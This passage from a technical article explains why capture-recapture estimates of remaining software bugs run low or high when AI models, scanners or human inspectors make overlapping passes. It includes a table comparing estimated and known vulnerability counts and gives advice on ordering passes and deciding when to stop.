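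The larger problem is that some bugs are much easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 10 easy bugs, which each pass finds 90 percent of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each pass finds 10 percent of the time. On average, a pass finds 11 bugs, and two passes have 8.3 in common. From those numbers, the formula gives a total of 14.6 bugs, although the program has 30. The estimate is too low because both passes find most of the easy bugs, and the formula gives a lower total when the passes have more bugs in common.

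We can check the size of this error in cases where researchers already knew the answer. The first two rows below use results from Tal and colleagues, whose study included 108 known vulnerabilities. The third row uses a small test by Calboreanu, in which xAI's Grok 4.3 looked for five planted defects and missed the same one in every run.

| Two searches | Found by each | Found by both | Found by either | Estimated total | Known total |
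|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk's scanner and Claude Opus 5 | 89 and 85 | 73 | 101 | 104 | 108 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 85 and 73 | 71 | 87 | 87 | 108 |
| Two runs of Grok 4.3 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Snyk's scanner is conventional software that applies fixed rules, so it works very differently from Opus 5. The estimate from that pair is close, though it implies that 3 vulnerabilities remained when there were actually 7. The estimate from the two Claude models implies that almost nothing was left to find, but they had missed 21. Estimates from two runs of one model can be even less accurate. In *GUITAR-Bench*, the average overlap between DeepSeek runs implies a total of about 33 defects, but there were 95.

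The two Claude models also shared a set of instructions. Claude Code's built-in security review excludes one class of vulnerability and restricts reports of two others. Opus 5 found 9 of the 20 known vulnerabilities in these classes with the built-in review and 16 with a general prompt, even though the general-prompt run covered one fewer app. When two passes share the same reporting exclusions, the bugs left out of both reports are also missing from the estimate.

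Human inspectors cause the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, note that inspections don't fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so it underestimates the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

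*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on a different problem, counting AI agents' actions that are missing from their logs. When the estimate combined activity logs with a record of what the agents had changed, its 95 percent interval included the true count in 269 of 277 runs. When it used only two activity logs, which the same outages affected, the interval included the true count in 10 runs. In simulations, the intervals could be badly wrong without looking unusual. Two passes by one model resemble the two activity logs because the second pass tends to miss the same things as the first.

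Skipping verification can make the estimate too high, because false positives that appear in only one pass increase *n*₁ or *n*₂ without increasing *m*. The estimate is also too high when finding something one way makes finding it the other way less likely. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this problem in a count of citations between parts of a text. One search looked for citations by label and the other for citations by name, and a writer who has used one has little reason to add the other.

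An informed pass creates this problem by design. Suppose the second pass in the example has the first 12 bugs in its prompt and skips them as instructed. It reports only its 4 new bugs, so *m* is zero and the formula divides by zero. If it repeats one old bug by mistake, the estimate is 12 × 5/1 = 60. The overlap now measures how well the critic follows instructions, even though the program is the same.

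### The order of passes and when to stop

This is a good reason to run independent passes first, as Diniz does. The overlap between two independent passes can be used for the estimate, and an informed pass can then look for what both missed. If the second pass is the informed one, the first list influences what it finds. Using a different model for the second pass should also make the estimate less biased. Cloudflare reports from its own search for security holes that different models each find a different share of the bugs.

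Teams that have already run several informed passes can still estimate the total number of bugs by adding an independent pass at the end. The verified running list is the first sample, and the new pass is the second. If Schmidt's 22 entries had all been true, and a fresh session found 12 true bugs of which 11 were in the file, the estimated total would be 22 × 12/11 = 24. If only 6 were in the file, the estimate would be 44, and the search would clearly be unfinished. The estimate is usually too low, so a high one is a stronger reason to continue than a low one is to stop.

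The value of another pass also depends on how much checking it creates. In Snyk's data, a first scan produced about two findings on the reference list for every one outside it, while a fifth scan added at least three outside the list for every new one on it. Some of those extra findings may be real, but a person has to check each one. Someone who, like Felsing, verifies every report by hand could record how many new true bugs each pass yields per hour of checking, and stop when that time would be better used to fix the bugs already found.
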